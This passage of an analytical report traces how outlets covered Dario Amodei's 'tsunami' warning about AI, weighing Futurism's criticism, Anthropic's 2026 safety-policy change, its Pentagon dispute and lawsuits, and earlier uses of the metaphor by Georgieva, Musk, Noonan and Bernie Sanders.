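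Searches found no coverage of the February interview by Xataka or Infobae, two other Spanish-language outlets, although both covered Amodei later in the year. *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* (Vallejo, 2026), published by Xataka on 18 August, took up the subject that Fortune had picked out. Its full headline translates as "'AI tends to concentrate power': Anthropic's CEO believes the solution is to regulate companies like his own". A weekend debate on X among influential people in the AI industry prompted the article.

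The first half of that headline is close to what Amodei had told Kamath six months earlier about the "natural grain" of the technology. The second half gives the remedy, a part of his answer that Fortune left out. Fortune's headline mentioned only his feelings. Readers who are told the remedy can ask whether it would work, or whether a company should have much influence over the rules that bind it.

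No German or Greek report of the interview came to light.

None came to light in Chinese either, but Chinese readers do get long interviews with Amodei. On 18 June 2026, the business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (roughly, "Anthropic CEO Amodei: safety red lines and a civilisational contract amid AI's exponential growth"). The article republishes the full text of a different interview, later than the one with Kamath, along with a summary, both from an account on the messaging app WeChat.

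A summary in this format can keep much of Amodei's argument. This one covers the Trust, including its power to appoint and remove most of Anthropic's directors, and his wish for compulsory testing and audits before companies release powerful models. He rejected both having no regulation at all and outright nationalisation. The summary also includes the dates and odds missing from the tsunami passage: he said AI might replace many entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and he put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10% to 25%.

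In that interview Amodei described AI's progress as smooth exponential growth that builds until it feels like an explosion, and he didn't expect a single moment when AI would suddenly slip out of control. Fortune's "about to skyrocket" fits this description poorly. The tsunami metaphor fits only in part, because a tsunami can travel for hours but still reaches the beach all at once.

The WeChat account added a note telling readers to judge for themselves, and said that Amodei's remarks had never been very friendly to "the great power of the East". Amodei had reason to expect a wary audience in China because he had called for controls on AI chip exports to the country. But this is one account's note on one interview, so it is little evidence of how the Chinese press would have treated the "tsunami" remark.

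A search for news stories might also miss a translation of this kind, because it would probably have a general title about Amodei's latest interview, with the tsunami remark somewhere in the middle, as in the podcast.

### Tracing the quotation

Angelo probably took Amodei's words from the podcast or a transcript of it. In his version of the remark on power, Amodei says "I would say almost overnight", while The Singju Post's version does not have "I would say". Such differences arise when people transcribe and tidy the same recording separately. He could not have taken the remark from the opening of the IANS story, which is about readiness and denial and doesn't mention how a few people came to lead the AI companies.

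Futurism, an American technology site, mocked the warning that same week. Its writer, Frank Landymore, quoted Amodei on the models "reaching human level intelligence", where the transcript has "reaching the level of human intelligence". Angelo didn't quote that sentence, so Landymore must have had another source, most likely the recording. He also kept "in my view", which Moneycontrol had replaced with an ellipsis, so on this point his openly hostile article quoted Amodei more fairly than Moneycontrol's neutral one.

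The source of the Spanish analysis is harder to identify. Like Angelo and Landymore, its writer called Kamath an Indian investor and used the name "WTF Is" for the podcast, whereas IANS and TelecomLive introduced him as a co-founder of Zerodha. This is weak evidence that the Spanish site followed one of the two American articles. Few readers outside India know Zerodha, so any foreign editor might have replaced it with "Indian investor", and IANS had also used the name "WTF Is" when Musk was the guest. The shared wording makes an American source somewhat more likely than an Indian one, but it is equally consistent with the writer having watched the episode.

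## Why did Futurism mock the warning, and does its criticism hold?

In Futurism, Frank Landymore dismissed Amodei's worry as a pretense. He accused Anthropic of "feigning concern" about a technology it was building and selling, in the same week that the company dropped its best-known safety pledge. He was right that Anthropic helps cause the disruption Amodei warned of and that it had dropped the pledge. He had weaker grounds for linking that decision to pressure from the Pentagon, and none of his arguments bears on whether human-level AI is close.

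### The meteorologist joke

Landymore opened *Anthropic CEO Warns of “Tsunami” on Horizon* by joking that he hadn't known meteorology was among Amodei's many credentials. Seismology would have suited the joke better, since undersea earthquakes cause most tsunamis.

Landymore then summarised the warning in stronger terms than Amodei had used. He wrote that the tsunami would arrive "as the tech surpasses human intelligence", whereas Amodei had spoken of models reaching that level. He quoted the milder wording in his next paragraph, so an attentive reader could spot the difference.

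Landymore also wrote that, according to Amodei, you're "simply lying to yourself" if you don't believe the warning. But Amodei had said that people come up with explanations, and a person can honestly mistake a wave for a trick of the light. The end of the interview supports Landymore's reading better. Amodei talks there about the "temptation to believe" that something can't happen because it would be too strange. That is closer to self-deception, though Amodei describes it as a common failing and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty.

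### Does the warning make AI seem inevitable?

Landymore grouped Amodei with Sam Altman, who has often said that AI will wipe out entire categories of jobs, and Microsoft's head of AI, who had predicted that AI agents would automate virtually all office tasks within a year and a half. Landymore argued that such forecasts, though they sound bad for business, reinforce "a fatalistic attitude toward the tech" by suggesting that it is bound to improve.

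The tsunami image supports Landymore's argument better than Amodei's surrounding remarks do. Amodei does treat further progress as close to certain, telling Kamath that extending a simple curve lets you "predict the future for free". But he doesn't treat the consequences as settled, since his complaint about governments makes sense only if they could do something useful.

Landymore could have found better evidence in the safety policy that Anthropic published that week. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". If every leading company reasons this way, none stops, and progress continues partly because each expects it to. In a companion article, *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, Landymore found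 "a kernel of truth" in this logic but asked why it should stop Anthropic from leading by example, and pointed out that political climates change.

He gave no evidence that these forecasts make the public fatalistic. A frightening forecast could just as easily lead people to demand regulation.

### The software sell-off

Landymore next argued that if a tsunami is coming, Anthropic "has a major hand in it". Fortune had made the same point more gently. Both cited the fall in software shares after Anthropic released Claude Cowork. Landymore wrote that the fall wiped out "hundreds of billions of dollars", while Fortune called it a "trillion-dollar" sell-off.

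Neither writer named an index, a period or a source. Both figures could be right, because losses over a week can be several times those of the worst day, and the total depends on which companies one counts. Landymore's figure is safer because it would be true for almost any choice of period and companies. Both figures measure a fall in the companies' market value, which reflects investors' guesses about future profits, not business already lost.

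The sell-off supports Landymore's point about Anthropic's role. It fits less well with his suggestion that executives are peddling dire predictions, because investors were reacting to a product. It also fits poorly with Amodei's claim that people are dismissing the wave as a trick of the light, since investors who rushed to sell their software shares were not dismissing it.

People who helped cause a danger can still legitimately warn about it, and their involvement may even make them better informed. But it also raises the question of why they don't stop, which Kamath had already asked Amodei.

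### Talk of conscious machines

Landymore also accused Anthropic of treating its models too much like people. He mentioned that the company let a model publish its "reflections" in a Substack newsletter, and wrote that Anthropic was "consistently dangling the possibility that it may already be conscious".

Amodei's answers to Kamath contradict the word "already". According to The Singju Post's transcript, Kamath raised the subject, and Amodei said nobody knows what human consciousness is, so nobody knows whether AI has it. He suspected it emerges in systems complex enough to reflect on their own decisions. He didn't think today's models were conscious, but he expected later ones to be "at some point", under most definitions.

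The rest of the charge has more support. Amodei said he didn't think the models differed from brains "in the fundamental ways that matter". He described an "I quit this job" button that lets a model end a conversation. Models mostly use it when faced with extremely violent or brutal material. He also said that a co-founder gave Claude his diary and asked for comments, and that Claude suggested other fears he might have and was mostly right. A CNN report carried by the Canadian broadcaster CP24 (2026) reproduced a post by Anthropic's Amanda Askell, who wrote that a document used inside the company had become "endearingly known as the 'soul doc'".

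The button may be a sensible precaution if there is some chance that models can suffer. Landymore objected that such talk "plants the idea" that AI is on its way to becoming all-powerful. But consciousness and power are separate matters. An insect may have experiences even though it isn't clever, and a program could outdo every human mathematician and experience nothing.

### What Anthropic changed in its safety policy

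Landymore's most serious charge was hypocrisy. He wrote that Anthropic had abandoned a pledge not to train or release a model without adequate guardrails, "undermining the company's entire raison d'etre".

Anthropic did make the pledge. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

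Anthropic replaced this on 24 February 2026, the day Kamath released the interview. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead and hasn't yet made a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or if all its close competitors have made such a case and Anthropic hasn't matched them. These commitments cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic no longer promises to wait if a careless rival is about as far along.

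In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund found that the old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Anthropic didn't mention this when it described the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Many people had taken the pledge as binding, and the company had not corrected them.

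Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it called "nonbinding". Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but came to think it was better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. They still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

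They also argued that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. In the tsunami passage, Amodei was disappointed that people explained the wave away. A leading AI company halting its own work would have been much harder to explain away than a podcast interview, so by not pausing, Anthropic gave up one of its best means of convincing people.

In a blog post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it had proved difficult to tell whether a model had crossed a danger level, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and some future safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone. The second reason is close to what Amodei told Kamath about governments failing to act, but he treated their inaction as a cause for concern, while his company gave it as a reason to promise less. The two positions are consistent, but it is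 easy to see why Landymore found the reasoning convenient.

Landymore missed the most damaging line in the interview. Asked about his motives, Amodei said that Anthropic had always tried to make few promises and "to keep the ones that we make". Listeners first heard this on the day the company withdrew its best-known promise. Landymore instead ended his article with Amodei's complaint that "there certainly hasn't been action". Because the quote comes straight after the charge of hypocrisy, Amodei seems to be condemning his own company, but he was talking about society and governments.

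The policy kept changing. By 8 July, the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed four more versions.

### Did the Pentagon force the change?

Landymore wrote that Anthropic had dropped the pledge "amid pressure from the Pentagon". Anthropic did receive an ultimatum from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, on 24 February, the same day it published the new policy, but Hegseth did not ask it to drop the pledge.

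The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't directly see what the military did with the model.

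At the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work as a possible route for spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

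The scaling policy governs how Anthropic handles catastrophic risks, and changing it gave the military no new permission to use Claude. An Anthropic spokeswoman said the two matters were unrelated. CNN's reporters wrote, in the version CP24 carried, that a connection was "not clear". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN that the change reflected confidence in the product rather than military pressure, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Landymore's companion article raised the possibility of a "capitulation" and quoted Kaplan's denial that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

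Anthropic is unlikely to have written and approved a 19-page policy in response to a meeting held the same day. But the wider dispute had been running for months, and the company openly cited Washington's political climate, so politics had some influence on the decision. Still, the evidence does not support the claim that Anthropic gave up the pledge to satisfy Hegseth.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Landymore's tsunami article doesn't mention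 the refusal.

The dispute then moved to two courts, where Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws. The dates below come from the California order, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
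|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California rules for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Appeals judges in Washington refuse to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court finds that the government unlawfully retaliated |
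| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. The Washington judges split two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The case was still open in November, when Morse thought the full court would probably rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

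Landymore called the Pentagon contract a "critical money faucet". Spread evenly over two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $15 billion in annual revenue that Kamath mentioned to Amodei. The blacklisting threatened far more. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

In their April order, excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Washington judges cited evidence that Anthropic had also gained financially from refusing. Amodei had told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes (we're #2 in the App store now!)". But he could hardly have counted on this when he refused, and a company feigning concern could easily have agreed. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about surveillance and weapons, but it is weaker evidence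 about the pledge, which dealt with different risks.

### What Amodei had already told Kamath

Kamath had raised much of Landymore's criticism with Amodei in person. When Kamath questioned his humility, Amodei replied that calling his own models dangerous was "not an effective marketing strategy".

He gave no sales figures, and there is some reason to doubt him. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the old policy as "a big part of Anthropic's pitch to businesses and consumers". A bank choosing an AI supplier may well prefer the one that worries most about safety. A warning can also advertise the product, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful.

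Amodei's claim that speaking out against the administration was difficult has better support. The government later submitted a record to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to justify its actions against his company, and that record includes *The Adolescence of Technology*, the cautionary essay Kamath had asked him about.

Amodei had been accused of seeking regulatory capture before Kamath asked him about it. In July 2025 he responded angrily to the suggestion, attributed to figures such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. He called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, responded by accusing him of "lobbying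 for regulatory capture against open source".

Amodei's answer to Kamath, that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, is fair for that law. But it doesn't show that "all the proposals" Anthropic has made or will make are equally harmless to competitors, as he went on to claim. It also doesn't address Nvidia's complaint, because a rule could exempt every small company and still hamper a large one that gives its models away. Nvidia also has an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic supports export controls that limit where Nvidia can sell its chips.

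Kamath then asked whether all this was "a bit like rich people saying capitalism is bad". Rich people who believed that, he said, could stop accumulating wealth and nudge their friends to do the same. Amodei replied that he didn't think AI was bad. He compared himself to a rich person who thinks capitalism is a force for good but needs moderating to deal with pollution and inequality.

That resolves the alleged contradiction, because a person can sell cars and support speed limits. But it doesn't fully answer Kamath, who was asking what Amodei would give up. Amodei said only that developers "might need to occasionally slow down a bit". Anthropic gave a more exact answer in the scaling policy it published the day the episode came out. It would slow down when it was clearly ahead, or when its rivals were being at least as careful.

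Amodei's best example of a sacrifice was from 2022. He said Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He thought the delay "probably" gave the world a few more months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. In his companion article, Landymore dismissed the story as "mythologizing", but offered no evidence against it.

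If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic once gave up a commercial advantage for safety. But he also said that once somebody else had released a model, "the arms race has kicked off, now we can release our model". Anthropic held back only until a competitor released first, and its 2026 policy follows much the same reasoning. The story is better evidence that the company has been consistent than that it would ever stop while its rivals continued.

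### Other critics and defenders

Some of Amodei's critics were much harsher than Landymore. On 27 February Fortune reported that the Pentagon had called him a "liar" with a "God complex". Landymore, who had little sympathy for either side, wrote that Trump administration officials had also accused Amodei of fear-mongering.

The same accusation appeared in a Fortune headline on 25 March about Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. In it, he warns that unemployment among new graduates will reach 35% within two years, forcing "Dario, Sam" (Amodei and Altman) to quit "AI fear-mongering". The last phrase may be the magazine's, since only the two names are in quotation marks in the headline. Either way, Warner's forecast was more specific and more alarming than anything Amodei had told Kamath about jobs, and a person can resent how AI executives talk while still expecting the damage they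 describe.

Amodei's defenders mostly spoke up about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Jack Shanahan once led Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and that Google left after its employees protested. In OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), he said people might expect him to side with the Pentagon, but he was "sympathetic to Anthropic's position" and found its two limits "reasonable". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did 149 former judges.

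The Pentagon's practical objection was that the limits left too much "gray area" and that it couldn't negotiate over individual uses. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control told Scientific American this could mean either that surveillance is impossible to define in the age of AI or that officials want to use Claude for the purposes the limits rule out and prefer not to say so.

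None of these people was defending the tsunami remark, and Shanahan could be right about autonomous weapons even if Amodei was wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Amodei could also be as self-interested as Landymore believed and still be right in his forecast. To show that the forecast was wrong, a critic would need evidence about what the models can do, and Landymore offered none.

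Amodei's motives matter because he gave no argument in the passage that human-level AI was near, so listeners had to take his word for it. His main defence, that warning about risks is bad for business, applies to only half of what he said. A company may well lose customers or political allies by calling its technology dangerous. But claiming that the technology will soon match human intelligence is good for business, especially for a company that had just raised money from investors.

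## Where did the tsunami image come from, and did Bernie Sanders take it from Amodei?

Others had compared AI to a tsunami before Amodei did. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), did so in May 2024, and Elon Musk did so at least twice in 2025. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, told an audience at Stanford University on 20 February 2026 that Congress and the American people were "very unprepared for the tsunami that is coming". Kamath released the Amodei interview four days later, so Sanders can't have taken the phrase from the published episode. Somebody in the technology industry may have passed it to him that week, but there is no evidence that anyone did, and he could have found it in plenty of other places.

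### Earlier uses

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Georgieva, at an event in Zurich | AI will hit the labour market like a "tsunami" |
| June 2025 | Musk | "tsunami of AI" |
| Autumn 2025 | Musk, on Joe Rogan's podcast | "supersonic tsunami" |
| January 2026 | Musk, on Peter Diamandis's podcast | "supersonic tsunami" |
| 23 January 2026 | Georgieva, at Davos | "like a tsunami hitting the labor market" |
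| 12–18 February 2026 | Peggy Noonan, in a newspaper column | "a tsunami coming at us" |
| About 16 February 2026 | Amodei, recording with Kamath in Bengaluru | "this tsunami is coming at us" |
| 20 February 2026 | Sanders, at Stanford | "the tsunami that is coming" |
| 22 February 2026 | First known reports of the Amodei teaser | |
| 24 February 2026 | Kamath releases the full episode | |

The earliest use found is Georgieva's remark in Zurich, which Confino (2024) reported in *AI will hit the labor market like a ‘tsunami,’ IMF chief warns*. It is unlikely to be the first, because people call almost any large and sudden change a tsunami.

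Noonan published *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami* between 12 and 18 February, quite possibly before Kamath interviewed Amodei. Her column mentions an interview that Amodei gave to Ross Douthat of the New York Times on a Thursday. *Anthropic’s Chief on A.I* (2026), a computer-generated analysis of the language in that interview, links to a Times page dated 12 February, and a copy of Noonan's column was online by 18 February.

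Her wording and Amodei's are close, and she spent several paragraphs on his January essay, which gave him a reason to read the column. But "coming at us" is an obvious phrase for a wave, and he was travelling in India that week. He could equally have picked up the image in Davos, where he and Georgieva both spoke in January, or thought of it himself.

Kamath could also have heard the image before he titled the episode. He was at Davos too, and he had interviewed Musk in late 2025, around the time Musk spoke with Rogan. The label "AI tsunami" was also already in use. *Elon Musk Predicts AI 'Tsunami' Will Purge Desk Jobs* (Alleyne, 2025) had used it in a subheading three months earlier, and Noonan had used it in her title.

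### What each speaker meant

Georgieva was talking about jobs. In Zurich she said there was "very little time" to get people and businesses ready. At Davos, according to Fortune, she said AI tends to eliminate the tasks that make up entry-level jobs, so young people find it harder to get a first position. She asked, "Where are the guardrails?" and called unregulated, market-driven use of AI her biggest worry.

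Her own figures fit the metaphor poorly, because a tsunami harms the people it reaches, while many of the workers affected by AI could benefit. IMF research found that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and that roughly half the workers exposed to it could be better off. In the remaining 30% or so of jobs, AI may take over key tasks, which would still be an enormous disruption.

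Musk's version emphasizes speed. A "supersonic" tsunami would be faster than any real one, which crosses the deep ocean at about the speed of an airliner. He told Rogan that AI would take over computer work "like lightning", while jobs such as cooking and farming would last much longer. He expected "a lot of trauma and disruption along the way".

Musk also expects people to welcome the result. In January he told Diamandis that AI and robotics would create so much abundance that nobody would need to save for retirement, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Georgieva, by contrast, wanted people to start preparing at once.

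In Noonan's column, the people on the beach see the wave clearly, think "It's huge" and "We can't stop it", and wonder which way to run. By the end, they are wondering whether the land is flat all around, with nowhere to go. Noonan was also suspicious of the people giving the warnings. She found an undercurrent of "Ya can't say I didn't tell ya!" in Amodei's essay and called this kind of statement "the warning that offloads responsibility".

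Amodei's onlookers see the wave but talk themselves out of believing it, while Noonan's believe what they see and feel helpless. The same people can't be doing both. People in denial need to be convinced, but another warning may make matters worse for people who already feel helpless and need to hear what can be done.

Moneycontrol and Firstpost wrongly attributed to Amodei a sentence about standing on a shore while a massive wave builds. That sentence is closer to Noonan's scene than to his, but there is no evidence that either outlet had read her. Most writers would first think of a person on a beach looking out at a wave, while the "trick of the light" is distinctively Amodei's.

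Sanders used the image to warn that Congress isn't ready for the wave. His use of it is closer to Amodei's than to Musk's or Noonan's. But Amodei blamed government inaction on an unaware public, while Sanders, at least in his later speeches, blamed AI companies' election spending.

### Sanders at Stanford

Sanders had been making the argument for some time before he used the word "tsunami". In an earlier Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he complained that AI was getting "far too little discussion in Congress, the media and within the general population". On 4 February, his office announced in *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California* that he would go to California to question the people building the technology.

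About a week before he spoke at Stanford, Sanders said on a press call that Congress and the American people were "totally unprepared for the extraordinary transformations" that AI and robotics would bring (VTDigger, 2026). At Stanford he repeated the warning in nearly the same words, but replaced the transformations with "the tsunami that is coming." Wherever he got the tsunami image, he was already giving the same warning without it.

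On the press call Sanders also referred to Amodei, Musk and Jim Farley, the head of Ford, as executives who had talked about AI taking jobs. So he was following both Amodei's and Musk's public statements, and Musk had been using the tsunami image in public for months to talk about jobs. If Sanders borrowed the image from a technology executive, Musk is at least as likely a source as Amodei.

The timing rules out the episode as Sanders's source and makes the teaser a very unlikely one. The Guardian posted its story about the Stanford event at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 20 February, which was the morning of 21 February in India. The first known reports of the teaser appeared on 22 February. The teaser may have been online a little earlier, but Sanders would have had to come across it within hours of its release by a podcast in Bengaluru. Amodei almost certainly didn't take the image from the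 Stanford speech either, because the interview was almost certainly recorded before Sanders gave it.

The remaining possibility is a private conversation. Sanders and Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, had met technology leaders earlier the same day, according to San José Spotlight's *Bernie Sanders warns about AI tsunami at Stanford town hall* (2026). Both men declined to name them. Khanna said only that they were "senior leaders" at the "most prominent tech companies", as Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’*.

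Amodei was in Bengaluru on 16 February and in New Delhi on the 19th. He could have flown back in time for a meeting on the 20th, but there is no report that he attended one. A colleague might have attended, or an executive from another company might have used the image.

Sanders picked up at least one metaphor in California. Speaking in the Senate five days later, he said researchers there had told him that the AI companies were building a plane while flying it. This makes it slightly more plausible that he heard the tsunami metaphor the same way, although he doesn't seem to have credited anyone with that one.

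Reporters at Stanford gave the word different emphasis. Gambino quoted the tsunami sentence near the top but opened with Sanders's claim that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of the change. The Stanford Daily's *Sanders, Khanna denounce role of AI in wealth inequality* (2026) left the image out. The San José Spotlight headline and Digital Watch's *Stanford speech warns of AI tsunami* both changed "the tsunami" to "AI tsunami", as Kamath's title did with Amodei's words.

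*U.S. faces fast loss of 100 million jobs to Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the left-wing newspaper People's World, put "a tsunami of lost jobs" in quotation marks and attributed the warning jointly to Sanders, other senators and the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation. Neither Gambino nor San José Spotlight quoted Sanders using that phrase. He had used "tsunami" to describe the whole AI revolution, including its effects on democracy and human relationships, but People's World applied it only to jobs.

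### His later speeches

On 25 February, the day after Kamath released the episode, Sanders gave the Senate speech that the Congressional Record printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026). He reused much of his Stanford material, including the question of who is pushing the AI revolution, who benefits and who gets hurt. He dropped the tsunami image, although the speech was a natural occasion to quote the interview, and said instead that Congress was "way, way behind where it should be".

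Sanders did quote Amodei twice in that speech, on other subjects. He said Amodei had written that recent breakthroughs made it clear AI was only "a few years" from being better than humans at essentially everything. This comes from the January essay, but Sanders left out Amodei's condition that progress stay exponential. He also quoted Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans".

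Sanders used that phrase again, with Amodei's name, in an op-ed for Fox News that spring, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back* (Sanders). The American Bazaar also found it in the caption of one of his social media posts. When Sanders gets a useful line from Amodei, he repeats it and credits him, but he did neither with the tsunami image.

Sanders did not repeat the image in his other speeches and articles found for this report. At a panel on 29 April he described AI as "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). His Wall Street Journal op-ed, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (Sanders), does not use the tsunami image or name Amodei. Neither does Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders warns of 'the most transformative economic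 revolution'*, a report on the Maine stop of his "Fight Oligarchy" tour.

In June Sanders spoke at the National Press Club in Washington, gave an interview to the public broadcaster NPR and addressed the Senate again. He didn't use the tsunami image or mention Amodei in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026) or in his Senate speech of 22 June. The National Press Club's *Sanders takes aim at Trump, mainstream Democrats, corporate media in remarks* contains neither, but a short article about a 48-minute event could easily omit a passing phrase.

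By spring Sanders was also describing the public differently. "The American people see what is coming," he wrote for Fox News. "And they don't like it." That is close to the opposite of what Amodei told Kamath, and it seems to conflict with Sanders's own claim in February that Americans had "not a clue". Both claims could be true if people sense a big change without grasping how big or how fast it will be, but he didn't say so.

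### The moratorium, and why Khanna opposed it

Sanders's answer to the tsunami was a moratorium on building data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. He first called for one in December 2025, according to SFGATE's *Bernie Sanders is coming to interrogate California's tech leaders over AI* (2026). He told the Senate in February that slowing AI down would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

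In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one. As Sanders explained it in June, construction could resume only after the country had met three conditions:

- The government reviews AI products and approves them before release.
- The economic gains go to workers as well as to the owners of technology companies.
- Data centres don't raise electricity prices, harm communities or damage the environment.

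Congress could write a requirement for approval before release into law fairly directly. The condition about workers is much harder to define, because Sanders didn't say how large a share they should get or who would decide when they had it. A moratorium that depends on it could last indefinitely. It would also work only indirectly, by limiting the supply of computing power. Companies could still improve their models on the machines they already have, or build new data centres abroad.

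Khanna spoke alongside Sanders and agreed with much of his diagnosis. He told the Stanford audience that the country was in a "new gilded age", a comparison Fortune used four days later to open its article on Amodei. In an op-ed, *We need new tech social contract reclaim AI from billionaires*, Khanna cited the economist Gabriel Zucman's finding that about 19 billionaires hold wealth equal to 12.5% of annual US output. But he wouldn't support the moratorium, and said he wanted to "steer" AI.

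He favoured a "Singapore model" for data centres, with an emphasis on renewable energy and efficient water use. He told San José Spotlight that where data centres strain the local grid, technology companies should pay for it and "can't put that burden on the local community". He also set out seven principles for AI, which according to The Stanford Daily included giving workers a share of productivity gains and making it easier for companies to hire people instead of AI agents.

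Khanna's approach deals with electricity bills more directly than a ban does and lets useful construction continue. It does much less about speed, which was Sanders's main complaint. A company that can afford its own power could build as fast as before, and the leading AI companies can afford a lot of power.

Amodei also talked to Kamath about steering AI, which fits badly with the image of a tsunami. Sanders had the same problem with his own image, because he followed it with "We have got to slow this thing down".

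Sanders's proposals have since become more ambitious. In June he introduced a bill to give the public half the stock of the major AI companies, through a fund that would pay dividends to Americans. On 1 December he called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

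### A paper in defence of the metaphor

One academic-looking paper defends Amodei's comparison at length. It lists no university, and its only listed author is Zen Revista, which may be the name of a publication, since "revista" is Spanish and Portuguese for "magazine". The paper is on Zenodo, where researchers can upload their own work without peer review, so readers have to judge it on its arguments, much as they would an anonymous essay.

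According to the abstract, Amodei compared AI's impact to a tsunami because it is "vast, swift, and critically underestimated". The author argues that the metaphor captures three breaks with the past: automation now threatens mental work more than manual work, AI systems have begun to speed up their own development, and their computing needs put national power grids at risk.

Of these descriptions, only "critically underestimated" matches Amodei's complaint. He didn't mention electricity, jobs or AI improving itself in the tsunami passage, though he has written about some of them elsewhere. Arguing that AI will be large and fast doesn't show that people are explaining it away, so the paper defends the metaphor as Georgieva and Musk used it. As a remedy, it proposes a new kind of professional, the "intelligence curator", who directs AI agents and judges their work.

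### Did the interview spread the phrase?

The clearest evidence that the image caught on would be people using it for their own purposes and crediting Amodei. News reports about the interview don't show this, because reporters would have quoted him anyway. Zen Revista credits him and builds an argument on the comparison. No similar example from a politician, executive or columnist was found.

Counts of news stories or internet searches for "AI tsunami" before and after 24 February would also help, but none turned up. They would be easy to misread. Musk, Georgieva, Noonan and Sanders had all used the image in the seven weeks before the episode, so a higher count in March might only reflect a rise that had already begun. Reprints of the IANS report would also need to be counted as one story. Comparing countries would be more informative. If the interview popularised the phrase, its use should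 have grown faster in India, where Kamath is famous and IANS has many of its clients, than in the United States, where people had already been hearing it from Musk.

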